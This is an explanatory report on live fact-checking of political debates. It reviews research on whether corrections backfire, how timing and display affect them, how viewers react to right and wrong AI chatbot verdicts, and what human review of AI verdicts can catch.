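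AI now writes some of the notes too. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that eight bots contributed about 10 percent of them. By January 2026, AI writers accounted for about 18 percent of the notes that raters found helpful, according to Indicator. AI can draft notes quickly, but waiting for people to approve them still causes a delay.

Requiring approval doesn't stop every mistake from spreading either. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly stated that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Only some users could see the draft, and X never approved it. Screenshots spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted. A wrong verdict from a live fact-checking system could spread the same way.

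## What corrections do to viewers' beliefs

An accurate, timely verdict helps only if viewers believe and remember it. For years, many journalists and researchers feared that correcting a politician would make his supporters believe the false claim more strongly.

### How the backfire effect became famous

Researchers call this reaction the backfire effect. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported it in *When Corrections Fail*, after experiments with American college students in 2005 and 2006. Every student read a realistic news article in which a politician made a misleading claim, and a randomly chosen group read a version that also corrected the claim. The students then rated their agreement with the claim from 1 to 5.

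Nyhan and Reifler thought that people might argue in their heads against unwelcome facts, and that someone who argued hard enough could end up with more reasons for the old belief than before. They tested this with the equation:

agreement = β₀ + β₁C + β₂I + β₃CI + β₄K

C is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the others, I is ideology from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), and K is political knowledge. The correction changes a student's agreement by β₁ + β₃I, so its effect can differ between liberals and conservatives. If that sum is positive for conservatives, the correction has backfired among them.

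In the first experiment, 130 students read about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some also read a correction describing an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who didn't see the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived, compared with 64 percent of those who saw it. Among everyone else, agreement was 22 percent without the correction and 13 percent with it.

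The doubling comes from a sample of only 33 conservatives. The percentages imply that no more than nine of them agreed after reading the correction, and the margin of error on the difference is about 33 points, as large as the difference. The backfire was still statistically significant in the regression, which used all 130 students and their full five-point answers.

The other experiments gave mixed results:

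| Misleading claim | Effect of the correction on the group most likely to believe it |
|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Backfired among conservatives |
| Iraq had banned weapons (2006, simpler wording) | Worked among conservatives |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue | Backfired among conservatives (36% to 67% agreement) |
| Bush banned stem cell research | No clear effect on liberals |
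| The US invaded Afghanistan to build a gas pipeline | No significant effect |

The tax result is harder to dismiss as chance, because it came from 60 conservatives. The failure to repeat the Iraq result a few months later matters more. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that conservatives cared less about the war by then, or that the simpler question left less room for argument. The 2005 question had let students explain the failure to find weapons by supposing they were hidden.

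Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, describes how others exaggerated a finding he had published with Reifler. The two had written that corrections can sometimes increase false beliefs, but ABC News told its audience that people ignore or twist any facts that contradict their beliefs. The exaggerated version seemed to explain why false beliefs persist despite corrections. In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found banned weapons in Iraq, after more than a decade of reporting that they hadn't.

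### Looking for it again

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale, with about 10,100 people and 52 issues. Their results, published in 2019, showed no consistent sign of it. Discussing the early results with Poynter (2016), they said that people across the political spectrum had moved at least part of the way towards the facts. Partisanship still mattered, since people were especially glad to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

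In a later experiment by Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter on Donald Trump's claims about crime, correct crime figures reduced false beliefs among supporters of both presidential candidates. Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare, and his change of mind is somewhat persuasive because he helped make the effect famous.

A likely reason for the earlier findings is that people's answers to survey questions are unstable. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, and again three weeks later. One group read a correction of about 60 words after each first rating, and the other group didn't. Some of the claims came from Wood and Porter, who had chosen them as especially likely to provoke a backfire effect.

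In the first experiment, with 388 people, an average of 12.7 percent of the corrected group raised their belief in a claim by two points or more, compared with 24 percent of the group that saw no corrections. A second experiment with 532 people gave similar results. Neither experiment found any claim for which this kind of backfire was more common with a correction than without one.

Belief rose most often for claims on which people gave inconsistent answers even without a correction. This inconsistency accounted for 37 percent of the variation between claims in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second. For example, many Americans have no settled view on whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, contains meat, so someone might answer 3 one month and 6 the next.

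Nyhan and Reifler compared randomly chosen groups, so unstable answers would not push their results in one direction. But in a group of 33, a few careless answers can create a large difference by chance. An earlier review of 31 studies by Swire-Thompson and colleagues fits this explanation. It found that 81 percent of reported backfires came from single-question measures, though these made up only half of all measures. Backfires linked to people's politics had also appeared only in subgroups, and the kinds of subgroup varied between studies.

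The evidence also didn't support the original theory that corrections backfire because they threaten something people care about. If that were true, corrections should backfire most when beliefs are important or strongly held, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no such pattern.

### Where a rare effect may remain

Another version of the backfire effect involves familiarity rather than politics. A correction usually repeats the false claim, and repetition makes a claim feel familiar, which can make it seem true. This would be a problem for live fact-checking, because a pop-up has to quote or paraphrase the claim it corrects.

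The evidence that corrections backfire by making people believe the myths is thin. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was in an unpublished manuscript about a flyer on flu vaccine myths. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a study that tried to reproduce a similar published result with better measures and found no backfire.

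Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, studied people who see a correction without having seen the false claim. This will happen often during a debate, such as when a viewer looks up from a phone just as a verdict appears. In one of the study's invented news stories, a football team's chairman says that a player's absence was not due to a failed drug test. Readers who hadn't heard about any drug test might start to suspect that the player had failed one.

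The corrections caused no backfire immediately or a week later. In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately chose stories in which readers would doubt the correction, and found some mixed evidence of a backfire. Any remaining backfire is most likely among viewers who distrust whoever is correcting the claim. A broadcaster might create that distrust by showing verdicts from unfamiliar software without sources, so this is worth testing with real debate viewers.

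### How far beliefs move, and for how long

Corrections usually help, but they leave a good deal of false belief in place. According to Nyhan, meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show that corrections moderately improve the accuracy of people's beliefs. The improvement is smaller for real political issues than for invented stories. It may also be somewhat overstated, because journals are more likely to publish successful experiments.

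The gains also appear on both sides of politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), a review of recent research, reports that most studies find little or no difference in effectiveness between political groups. Even people who distrust fact-checkers tend to hold more accurate beliefs after a correction. The exceptions include some evidence that warning labels on Facebook and Twitter worked less well on Republicans.

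Researchers often express the size of such effects as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between the groups' averages / standard deviation

Three weeks after reading corrections, Swire-Thompson and colleagues' participants believed the false claims less than the other group had at the start. The difference (*d*) was about 1.2 standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. That is very large, but each person's score was an average over 21 claims, which reduces random variation and makes *d* bigger. Participants also had to rate how surprising each correction was, so they were unlikely to miss it.

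An experiment closer to ordinary reading produced smaller effects. Garrett and Weeks (2013), in *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions*, gave 574 American adults a blog post with false statements about who could see patients' electronic health records. Some also read a correction, whose effect works out to a *d* of 0.4 or 0.6, depending on when they saw it. At 0.6, the average person who saw the correction would have more accurate beliefs than about 73 percent of those who didn't.

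Even so, the group that saw the correction scored not far above the middle of the accuracy scale. The correction closed less than a quarter of the gap between the uncorrected group's score and a perfect one. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people keep using false information after someone has corrected it. One explanation is that a bare denial gives people nothing to replace the false claim. If Reyes says that the governor's budget cuts closed fourteen hospitals, the correction "Nine closed; five others still run emergency rooms" gives viewers a replacement that "False" alone does not.

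The benefits of a correction also fade. Nyhan reports that they sometimes last for weeks but often shrink, as people drift back towards their old belief or their party's position. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had returned to its earlier level. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on false political headlines helped at first, but that partisan bias returned within two weeks.

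Repeating a false claim weakens the effect of a correction. A viewer may see one pop-up about Reyes's figure in October, then hear the figure in his advertisements every evening until the election. The pop-up's effect could easily disappear before people vote. A system that recognises repeated claims could show the same correction each time, which might be more valuable than checking another minor claim.

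Live verdicts have a large advantage over articles because they reach people who heard the falsehood. Nyhan cites a study of Americans' web browsing before the 2016 election, which found that only 3 percent of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. A pop-up on the broadcast would reach a much larger share of the audience, including people who would never visit PolitiFact. Even a small effect on each viewer could add up to more than a large effect on the few who read a full article the next day.

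### Accepting the correction and keeping the candidate

A correction can change what people believe about a claim without changing what they think of the person who made it. *Processing political misinformation* tested corrections of statements Trump made in the 2016 campaign. His supporters believed the false statements less after the corrections but did not change their voting preferences.

Nyhan describes several experiments in which people took in new facts and then interpreted them to suit their politics, by blaming someone else or questioning the source. For example, if Governor Hale says that no rural hospital has closed and a verdict shows that nine have, one of her supporters may accept the nine and blame Governor Pike's budget. Another may decide that Hale misspoke, or that hospitals matter less than schools. Findings vary on whether corrections also change people's opinions about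 the issue itself.

Voters can be rational in sticking with a candidate after a fact-check corrects him. One wrong number is a fairly small reason to abandon a candidate whose policies they prefer, especially if the opponent also got numbers wrong. Supporters of live fact-checking therefore should not promise that it will make dishonest politicians lose votes. A politician who expects to keep his voters after a "False" rating has little reason to stop repeating the claim.

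Corrections can also be less effective when the claim comes from a popular politician. Porter and Wood (2019), in *False Alarm*, found that corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate, even when the person being corrected was from their own party. But among Republicans, corrections worked less well on Trump's misstatements than on identical ones from other people.

Who makes a correction seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Processing political misinformation*, the source of an explanation had less influence than whether people supported Trump. Nyhan and Reifler varied whether their 2006 articles came from the New York Times or Fox News and found no detectable difference, though students may not have noticed the name at the top of the page. A broadcaster is therefore unlikely to win over a candidate's strongest supporters just by putting a different organization's logo on the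 verdict.

### Does it help to correct at once?

The case for speed assumes that a correction works best before a false claim has time to settle. Garrett and Weeks tested this directly. After an accurate introduction to electronic health records, everyone in their experiment read the false blog post, which said that employers and officials, among others, had unrestricted access to people's records. The participants then fell into three groups:

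- The immediate group saw the false passages in red, with a fact-check at the bottom of the same page.
- The delayed group read the plain post, spent three minutes comparing pictures, then read the same fact-check.
- The control group saw no correction until the study was over.

Immediate correction raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 points on a scale from 7 to 49, compared with 3.3 points for delayed correction. But the effect differed greatly between people who liked electronic records and people who didn't. The table gives the improvement over the control group, calculated from the study's regression.

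| Attitude to electronic records beforehand | Delayed correction | Immediate correction |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| Neutral | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Strongly positive | +3.6 | +7.6 |

People who disliked the records were the most inclined to believe the false privacy claims. For those with the strongest dislike, the immediate correction did little or nothing, while the delayed one worked about as well as it did for everyone else. These estimates come from a regression that fits a straight line, so they are rough at the extremes. On these estimates, the immediate correction worked better than the delayed one for anyone above about 3 on the seven-point attitude scale, where the average was 4.8.

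Garrett and Weeks expected that an immediate correction might provoke people into arguing back, but found no sign of this. Instead, the critics seem to have trusted the fact-check less when it appeared beside the claim. The researchers suggest that seeing the two together made people choose between them, and they chose the one they already agreed with. In a debate, Reyes's supporters would be in the same position as these critics when they saw a verdict on Reyes. They might learn little from an instant correction, but nothing in the results suggests that it would make their beliefs less accurate than no correction would.

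Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, reached a different conclusion about the best time to correct a claim. In two experiments, 2,683 people read 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" label before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after it. Everyone rated the headlines again a week later, without labels.

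Labels shown after people read a headline reduced mistakes by 25.3 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for labels shown alongside the headline and 5.7 percent for labels shown beforehand, according to MIT News' *To combat false news, correct after reading*. If people misjudged 40 of every 100 headlines without labels, they would misjudge about 30 with labels afterwards, 37 with labels alongside and 38 with labels beforehand.

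The researchers had expected early warnings to work best. They suggest that a label shown after someone has formed an opinion works like feedback, which helps people remember the right answer. But everyone in the experiment had to rate each headline's accuracy, and MIT News points out that the results might differ for people who are just scrolling. They might also differ for people who are half-watching television.

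In Garrett and Weeks's experiment, a correction shown with the claim worked better than a later one, but Brashier and colleagues found the opposite in theirs. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Garrett and Weeks | Brashier and colleagues | Live debate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False material | One long blog post | Single headlines | A spoken sentence |
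| Correction | A full article | One word | A label, perhaps with a short text |
| "Later" means | After three minutes | Right after reading | Usually seconds to a minute |
| Beliefs measured | In the same session | A week later | For voters, up to election day |

Garrett and Weeks's immediate group also got much of its correction after the claim, because the fact-check appeared below the blog post. The group may therefore have benefited from feedback as well as from the red warnings. The experiment ended the same day, so it can't show which kind of correction people would have remembered longer.

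A live verdict most closely resembles Brashier and colleagues' "after" labels, because the software needs time to check a claim. This is mildly encouraging for live fact-checking, since a delay of a few seconds may do no harm and could even help. But in the experiment, nothing came between the headline and its label. If a verdict appears forty seconds after a claim in a debate, the viewer has heard several more sentences and may have forgotten the claim.

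Debate viewers also have less attention to give a correction than participants in experiments do. Garrett and Weeks required people in the immediate group to spend at least two minutes on the page, and on average they spent three. A debate viewer has a few seconds and is trying to listen at the same time. Experiments that ask people to read at their own pace therefore probably overestimate the effect of a pop-up. Researchers could test this better by showing people a recorded debate with verdicts at different delays, then asking them a week later what was true and who had said it.

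### Reading a verdict while someone is talking

The Squash team at Duke found that displaying a fact-check was one of the hardest parts of the project. Adair recalls that it was least clear whose statement a rating referred to when candidates answered one claim with another, because the same fact-check could apply to both.

Each pop-up also stayed on screen for 15 seconds, long enough for perhaps two more claims. A shorter display would have reduced this confusion but left viewers less time to read. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a viewer would have to stop listening and read for the full 15 seconds to finish a 60-word correction, the length that Swire-Thompson and colleagues used.

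Even with a selective system such as Verum Signal, which averaged 54 ratings per debate, candidates would often make another rated claim before the verdict on an earlier one disappeared. If 54 rated claims were spread randomly over 90 minutes, and each verdict appeared 40 seconds after the claim and stayed on screen for 15 seconds, this would happen for about 42 percent of claims.

*Beyond the Red Couch* (Adair, 2019) reports that the team showed 16 people State of the Union speeches by Obama and Trump with fact-checks on the screen. The viewers loved the idea of instant fact-checking and said they would welcome it on television, but the display often confused them, and some didn't understand the ratings. The sample was too small to measure how common these problems are. Because each speech had only one speaker, the test also couldn't show how often viewers would blame the wrong candidate.

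Some viewers assumed that a statement was true if no fact-check appeared, but a system like Squash showed nothing mainly because nobody had checked the claim before. During the Biden news conference where Squash found two matches in more than an hour, such a viewer would have taken nearly everything else as confirmed. Researchers have seen a similar "implied truth effect" with unlabelled headlines online. A small permanent notice that most claims have not been checked might help, though viewers may stop noticing it.

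The participants said they disliked ratings. Jessica Mahone, the social scientist who designed the team's later tests, was sceptical because most research suggests that people like ratings for making decisions easier. She planned to show about 500 people a fact-check summary with PolitiFact's "True" icon, the plain word "True", or no rating, and to ask how interested they were in using such a tool. The test would show what people want but not whether they understood or remembered the verdict, and a popular display could still mislead them.

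Chris Guess, Squash's technologist, pointed out that people watch debates while cooking dinner or looking after children, so the display has to make sense to someone who has just looked up. "REYES: 14 hospitals closed. State list shows 9" would be clearer than a meter pointing to "False", because it names the speaker, repeats the claim and gives the correct figure. For complicated claims, a broadcaster could wait for a change of topic and show the main corrections together. Viewers would see the corrections a few minutes late, but without another candidate talking at the same time. The results from Garrett and Weeks suggest that a short wait might also help with the viewers most resistant to correction.

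The most serious reason to keep live verdicts off the screen is the risk that they are wrong, because most people move towards what a correction tells them and can't easily tell when it is mistaken. He and colleagues found that people changed their trust in news headlines even when an AI chatbot's fact-check was wrong. Viewers may also confuse who said what, and they are likely to forget much of what they learn before they vote. Both are better reasons than the fear that corrections will backfire, which is a weak one.

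## How people respond to AI verdicts, right and wrong

People wrote the corrections in those experiments, and most were accurate. Live fact-checking software will sometimes be wrong, so it matters how viewers react to its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

### An early test with ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT 3.5's opinion below each one, some could click to see that opinion, and some saw a fact-check written by people.

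ChatGPT, which had no access to web search, labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines (90 percent) as false. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three as true and four as false, and giving an uncertain answer on the other 13.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 5 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 60 − 25 = 35 points. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points on average. ChatGPT's answers lowered it by 4.5 points, but the margin of error runs from a 10-point drop to a 1-point gain. The answers may therefore have had no effect.

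| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in share of people believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Uncertain | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points |
| False | Uncertain | 2 | +9.1 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |

The two significant changes account for 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. Belief in four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.8 points each, which lowered average belief in true headlines by 2.6 points. Belief in two of the 20 false headlines rose by 9.1 points each, which raised average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points.

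ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" answers did little good, and the human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either. Almost all of the human fact-checks' benefit, 15.6 of the 18 points, came from people believing more of the true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance to help in the same way.

The human fact-checks had an advantage because they were all correct and commented on each publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected responses to them a year later than the rest. The finding that belief increased after an uncertain answer is based on only two headlines.

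People who chose to click on ChatGPT's answer were more likely to believe false headlines than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT correctly said the headline was false. They may have clicked on headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that the answers misled them. But many evidently ignored a correct answer they had asked to see.

### A newer chatbot with web search

Current systems confirm true claims far more often than ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. In two experiments with 705 American adults, He and colleagues tested a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and live web search. Each person rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, their trust in eight recent political headlines before and after asking the chatbot about each one. The chatbot had to begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources.

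The researchers made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version by restricting which news outlets each could search and telling each which ideology to reflect. Both had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. In the first experiment, 412 people used one version for four headlines and the other for the remaining four. In the second, 293 people chose one version and kept it.

The left-leaning version labelled about 90 percent of headlines correctly. The right-leaning version correctly labelled 85 to 91 percent of false headlines and 80 to 86 percent of true ones. The table shows how trust changed on the five-point scale, with the effect size in brackets.

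| Headline | Verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (right) | +0.93 (0.47) | +1.09 (0.54) |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 (0.37) | −1.02 (0.42) |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (right) | −0.78 (0.37) | −0.85 (0.41) |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 (0.19) | +0.27 (0.14) |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The effect size is Cliff's delta, shown here without its sign. It compares a randomly chosen rating from before the chat with one from after it:

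δ = P(after is higher) − P(after is lower)

A value of 0 means the two sets of ratings overlap completely, and 1 means every rating in one set is higher than every rating in the other.

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust by about as much as a right verdict raised it. People were harder to mislead about false headlines, perhaps because many of those already seemed implausible.

These experiments had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from thinking about a headline again or guessing what the researchers wanted. Each version of the chatbot also nearly always gave the same verdict on the same headline, so the errors were concentrated on a few headlines, probably ones with confusing evidence. There may have been fairly good reasons to doubt those headlines, and a more careless mistake might persuade fewer people.

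The results also suggest that "supported" labels would do most of the good in a debate. Suppose the candidates make 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and a system labels 85 percent of each correctly. If viewers reacted as people did in the first experiment, the total changes in trust would be:

| Claims | Label | Number | Total change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Supported | 68 | +63 |
| True | Disputed | 12 | −12 |
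| False | Disputed | 17 | −13 |
| False | Supported | 3 | +1 |

Adding up trust in this way is crude, but the right verdicts clearly do more good than the wrong ones do harm. If a broadcaster showed only the "disputed" labels to save space, though, the harm from mislabeling 12 true claims would almost cancel the benefit of correctly labeling 17 false ones.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

Mistaken warnings lowered belief in those 12 true claims, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. The name comes from research on eyewitness memory, in which people who heard that a later account of an event contained errors tended to reject its accurate details too.

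Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found a similar effect with news headlines in three experiments with 1,313 people. They argue that following labels is a sensible habit, because most labels people have seen came from human fact-checkers and were right. If so, automated systems benefit from a reputation that human fact-checkers earned. Viewers might become more sceptical after seeing many wrong labels, but they would then also trust correct ones less.

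Leaving a claim unlabelled can also mislead people. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those six, but these participants rated the unlabelled headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

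This can be a reasonable inference. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, fact-checkers never make mistakes and warn about every falsehood they check. Let *p* be the probability a viewer gives a claim before seeing whether it has a warning, and *c* the viewer's estimate of the chance that someone checked it. If no warning appears, the probability becomes:

P(true, given no warning) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

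Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Reyes's claim is true and assumes that the system checks half of all claims. When no warning appears, the viewer's estimate rises to 82 percent. If the system really checks only a tenth of claims, the viewer has reasoned correctly from a wrong guess about coverage, and the estimate should have risen only to 72 percent.

Labelling true claims solves much of this problem. In the model, if fact-checkers also mark the true claims they check, a missing label means only that nobody checked the claim, so the estimate stays at 70 percent. Pennycook and colleagues tested this by asking 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. With only "FALSE" labels, people became more willing to share the unlabelled headlines. Adding "TRUE" to some of the true headlines slightly reversed this effect.

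Debate audiences may take a missing label as approval of the claim, as Squash's test viewers did. Labelling more claims leaves fewer for viewers to misinterpret, but the extra claims are likely to include harder ones, which the system will get wrong more often.

A fact-checker that shows "Unverifiable" instead of a verdict can still mislead people, and the label's effect is hard to predict. In two experiments by He and colleagues, the label lowered trust in false headlines both times, but it lowered trust in true headlines in the first experiment and slightly raised it in the second. DeVerna and colleagues found that uncertain answers made people more likely to believe false headlines.

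The wording may explain part of this disagreement. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that", which sounds like mild support, while the newer chatbot put "Unverifiable" first. For a debate, "No independent figures found yet" might be safer than either, but developers would need to test it on viewers.

### Party loyalty and AI verdicts

Surprisingly, trust in false headlines fell by similar amounts in He and colleagues' study whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their politics. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when people thought it did, but the difference was negligible (δ of about 0.1).

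The one exception was that when a true headline was far from a person's own politics, a chatbot that also seemed far from their politics raised trust less than a more moderate one did (δ of 0.27). If Hale makes a true claim and a system that seems to favour her marks it "supported", Reyes's supporters may be the hardest to convince.

People also preferred a checker from their own side. In the second experiment, 89 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning version and 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Many viewers would probably do the same if they could pick a fact-checking app during a debate.

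In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) studied short ratings instead of conversations. They asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". A second group saw political-bias labels from the news aggregator GroundNews, a third saw those labels reversed, and a fourth saw neither assessments nor labels.

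People's ratings of headlines closely followed ChatGPT's assessments, whatever their politics. They rated a headline from their own side much lower when ChatGPT called it inaccurate. Liberals reacted most strongly to negative assessments, and conservatives changed their ratings less. The effect of the GroundNews labels depended much more on politics. The labels worked well when a headline suited the reader's politics, but people discounted them when it didn't, and conservatives found them less persuasive.

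The paper's title overstates its results. GroundNews labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. GroundNews labels describe political slant while ChatGPT's assessments describe accuracy, so the two aren't directly comparable. The headlines ChatGPT called inaccurate may have looked less plausible anyway, so the ratings gap between its highest and lowest labels is probably larger than the labels' actual effect.

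Renault and colleagues provide stronger evidence that AI verdicts can improve beliefs. In their survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, whose fact-checking requests come mostly from Republicans, their reactions differed by party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. A broadcaster could therefore lose part of its audience by using a system whose brand has political associations.

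Research on social media posts supports this. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. It suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce their engagement with such posts, though people may engage less with a post and still believe it. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* reports a three-month trial in which an LLM wrote 1,614 Community Notes on X. Raters with different political views responded more positively to these than to human notes on the same posts, but a note can seem helpful and still be wrong.

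### Can people tell when to distrust a verdict?

Wrong verdicts would matter less if people could recognise them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims each. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, people could read two documents the system had used, then accept the verdict or say it needed more research.

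Participants accepted 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. If a system were right 85 percent of the time and people accepted its verdicts at those rates, they would accept 62 right verdicts and five wrong ones out of every 100. Errors would make up 8 percent of the verdicts they accepted, down from 15 percent of all verdicts, but they would also turn down 23 right ones.

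Explanations didn't help people catch errors. People accepted 39 percent of the wrong verdicts when the system justified its verdict, 32 percent when it explained its uncertainty and 36 percent when it gave only a verdict and a confidence score, but these differences were not statistically significant. Explanations did lead people to read less. Of those who received one, 55 to 57 percent opened all the documents, compared with 83 percent of those who didn't.

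Access to the evidence seems more useful. Warren and colleagues put the documents next to the verdict, and 64 percent of people opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people clicked only 10 to 28 percent of the time. But some people treated documents containing statistics as more credible, even though the researchers had hidden where the documents came from. A false budget figure could look convincing just because it is precise.

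Other experiments also suggest that help from an LLM can make people less careful. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers faster, and no less accurately overall, when they saw either source passages or LLM explanations. But they relied more on some of the answers when they saw an LLM explanation. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of people used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. When people were unsure, a friendly tone also made them more inclined to trust a chatbot.

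People miss misleading claims even when they have the data and plenty of time. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article about films, the dataset behind it and several checking tools, one of which used GPT-4.1 to give an automatic verdict. They had planted six claims in the article and could compare 79 verdicts on them.

| Researchers' label | Automatic checker agreed | Users agreed |
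|---|---|---|
| Verified | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The 29 "misleading" cases are repeated judgements of only two claims. Most of the errors were on the claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which was based on a true statistic, that dramas had the highest average rating. Politicians often misuse accurate figures in the same way. Users got three more cases right than the checker, but that difference is too small to mean much, and many had seen its verdict before giving their own. They were also very confident, averaging 6.35 out of 7 across all their verdicts.

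Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer offers some protection against its mistakes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including judgements of news headlines and deepfakes. When the AI wrongly disagreed with people's initial answers, they kept their own 80 percent of the time. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they changed their minds only 34 percent of the time.

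The researchers suggest collecting the human and AI judgements separately and having a second person decide when the two differ. This is feasible in a newsroom but not for someone watching at home.

Debate viewers also hear a claim before they see the verdict, so they may stick with their first impression too. But in experiments by He and colleagues, participants rated each headline before using the chatbot and still moved towards its wrong verdicts, which suggests that forming an impression first gives limited protection. These participants could shift their ratings slightly along a scale, whereas many of the tasks in Berger and colleagues' data required a choice between two answers. They had also just read an explanation with sources.

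### From a headline to a live debate

There is good evidence that AI verdicts influence people across party lines, and equally good evidence that wrong verdicts influence people too. Both results could easily occur because people treat a verdict as useful evidence and are only moderately good at spotting a bad one. If so, the benefit of AI fact-checking depends mainly on how accurate the system is. The evidence about wrong verdicts deserves more weight in a debate than it would for a chatbot that checks old rumours. Many claims in a debate will be new, with no fact-check for the system to find, and if most claims are true, even a low error rate will produce many false accusations.

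None of these experiments tested labels during a live broadcast, where their effects could be weaker or stronger. Participants in He and colleagues' experiments had to ask a question and could read an answer of up to 300 words before rating the headline again. A debate viewer might see two words for a few seconds, which should make both right and wrong verdicts less persuasive. But the viewer also has much less chance of catching an error than Warren and colleagues' participants, who had up to five minutes per claim and the evidence beside it.

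Loyalty is probably stronger in a debate as well, because a headline may favour one party, but a label on Reyes's claim criticises a person the viewer may plan to vote for. His supporters might resist it more than they would a verdict on a headline, and Hale's supporters might accept it too readily. The experiments also measured reactions straight away, so they can't show whether a wrong label would still affect people's beliefs on election day.

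Viewers will also see dozens of verdicts in one evening, and an obvious mistake could affect how they treat the rest. One participant in Thinh and colleagues' study stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after it got a claim wrong. If a nurse knows that her local hospital has closed, and the first verdict she sees is that it is open, she might ignore every correct verdict that follows.

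## What oversight verdicts on political speech need

Viewers accept many wrong verdicts, so a broadcaster has to decide who will check for mistakes and whether to check before or after a verdict appears. There are four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Added delay | Work during the debate | Errors people can catch | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only flags claims, and journalists check them | Minutes with an answer ready, often hours without | Heavy | Most of the software's errors on flagged claims | Claims the software never flagged, and the journalists' own mistakes |
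| An editor approves each AI verdict | A minute or two | Steady | Wrong words, speaker or match, or a source that doesn't support the verdict | Missing evidence, and mistakes that look plausible |
| Verdicts appear at once, and staff review them later | None | Little | The same errors, but after viewers have seen them | Anything nobody flags |
| No review | None | None | None | All of them |

Full Fact's journalists do the checking themselves, while Squash's developers added Gardener so an editor could approve each match. Verum Signal publishes first and corrects later, and Grok's replies on X appear without review.

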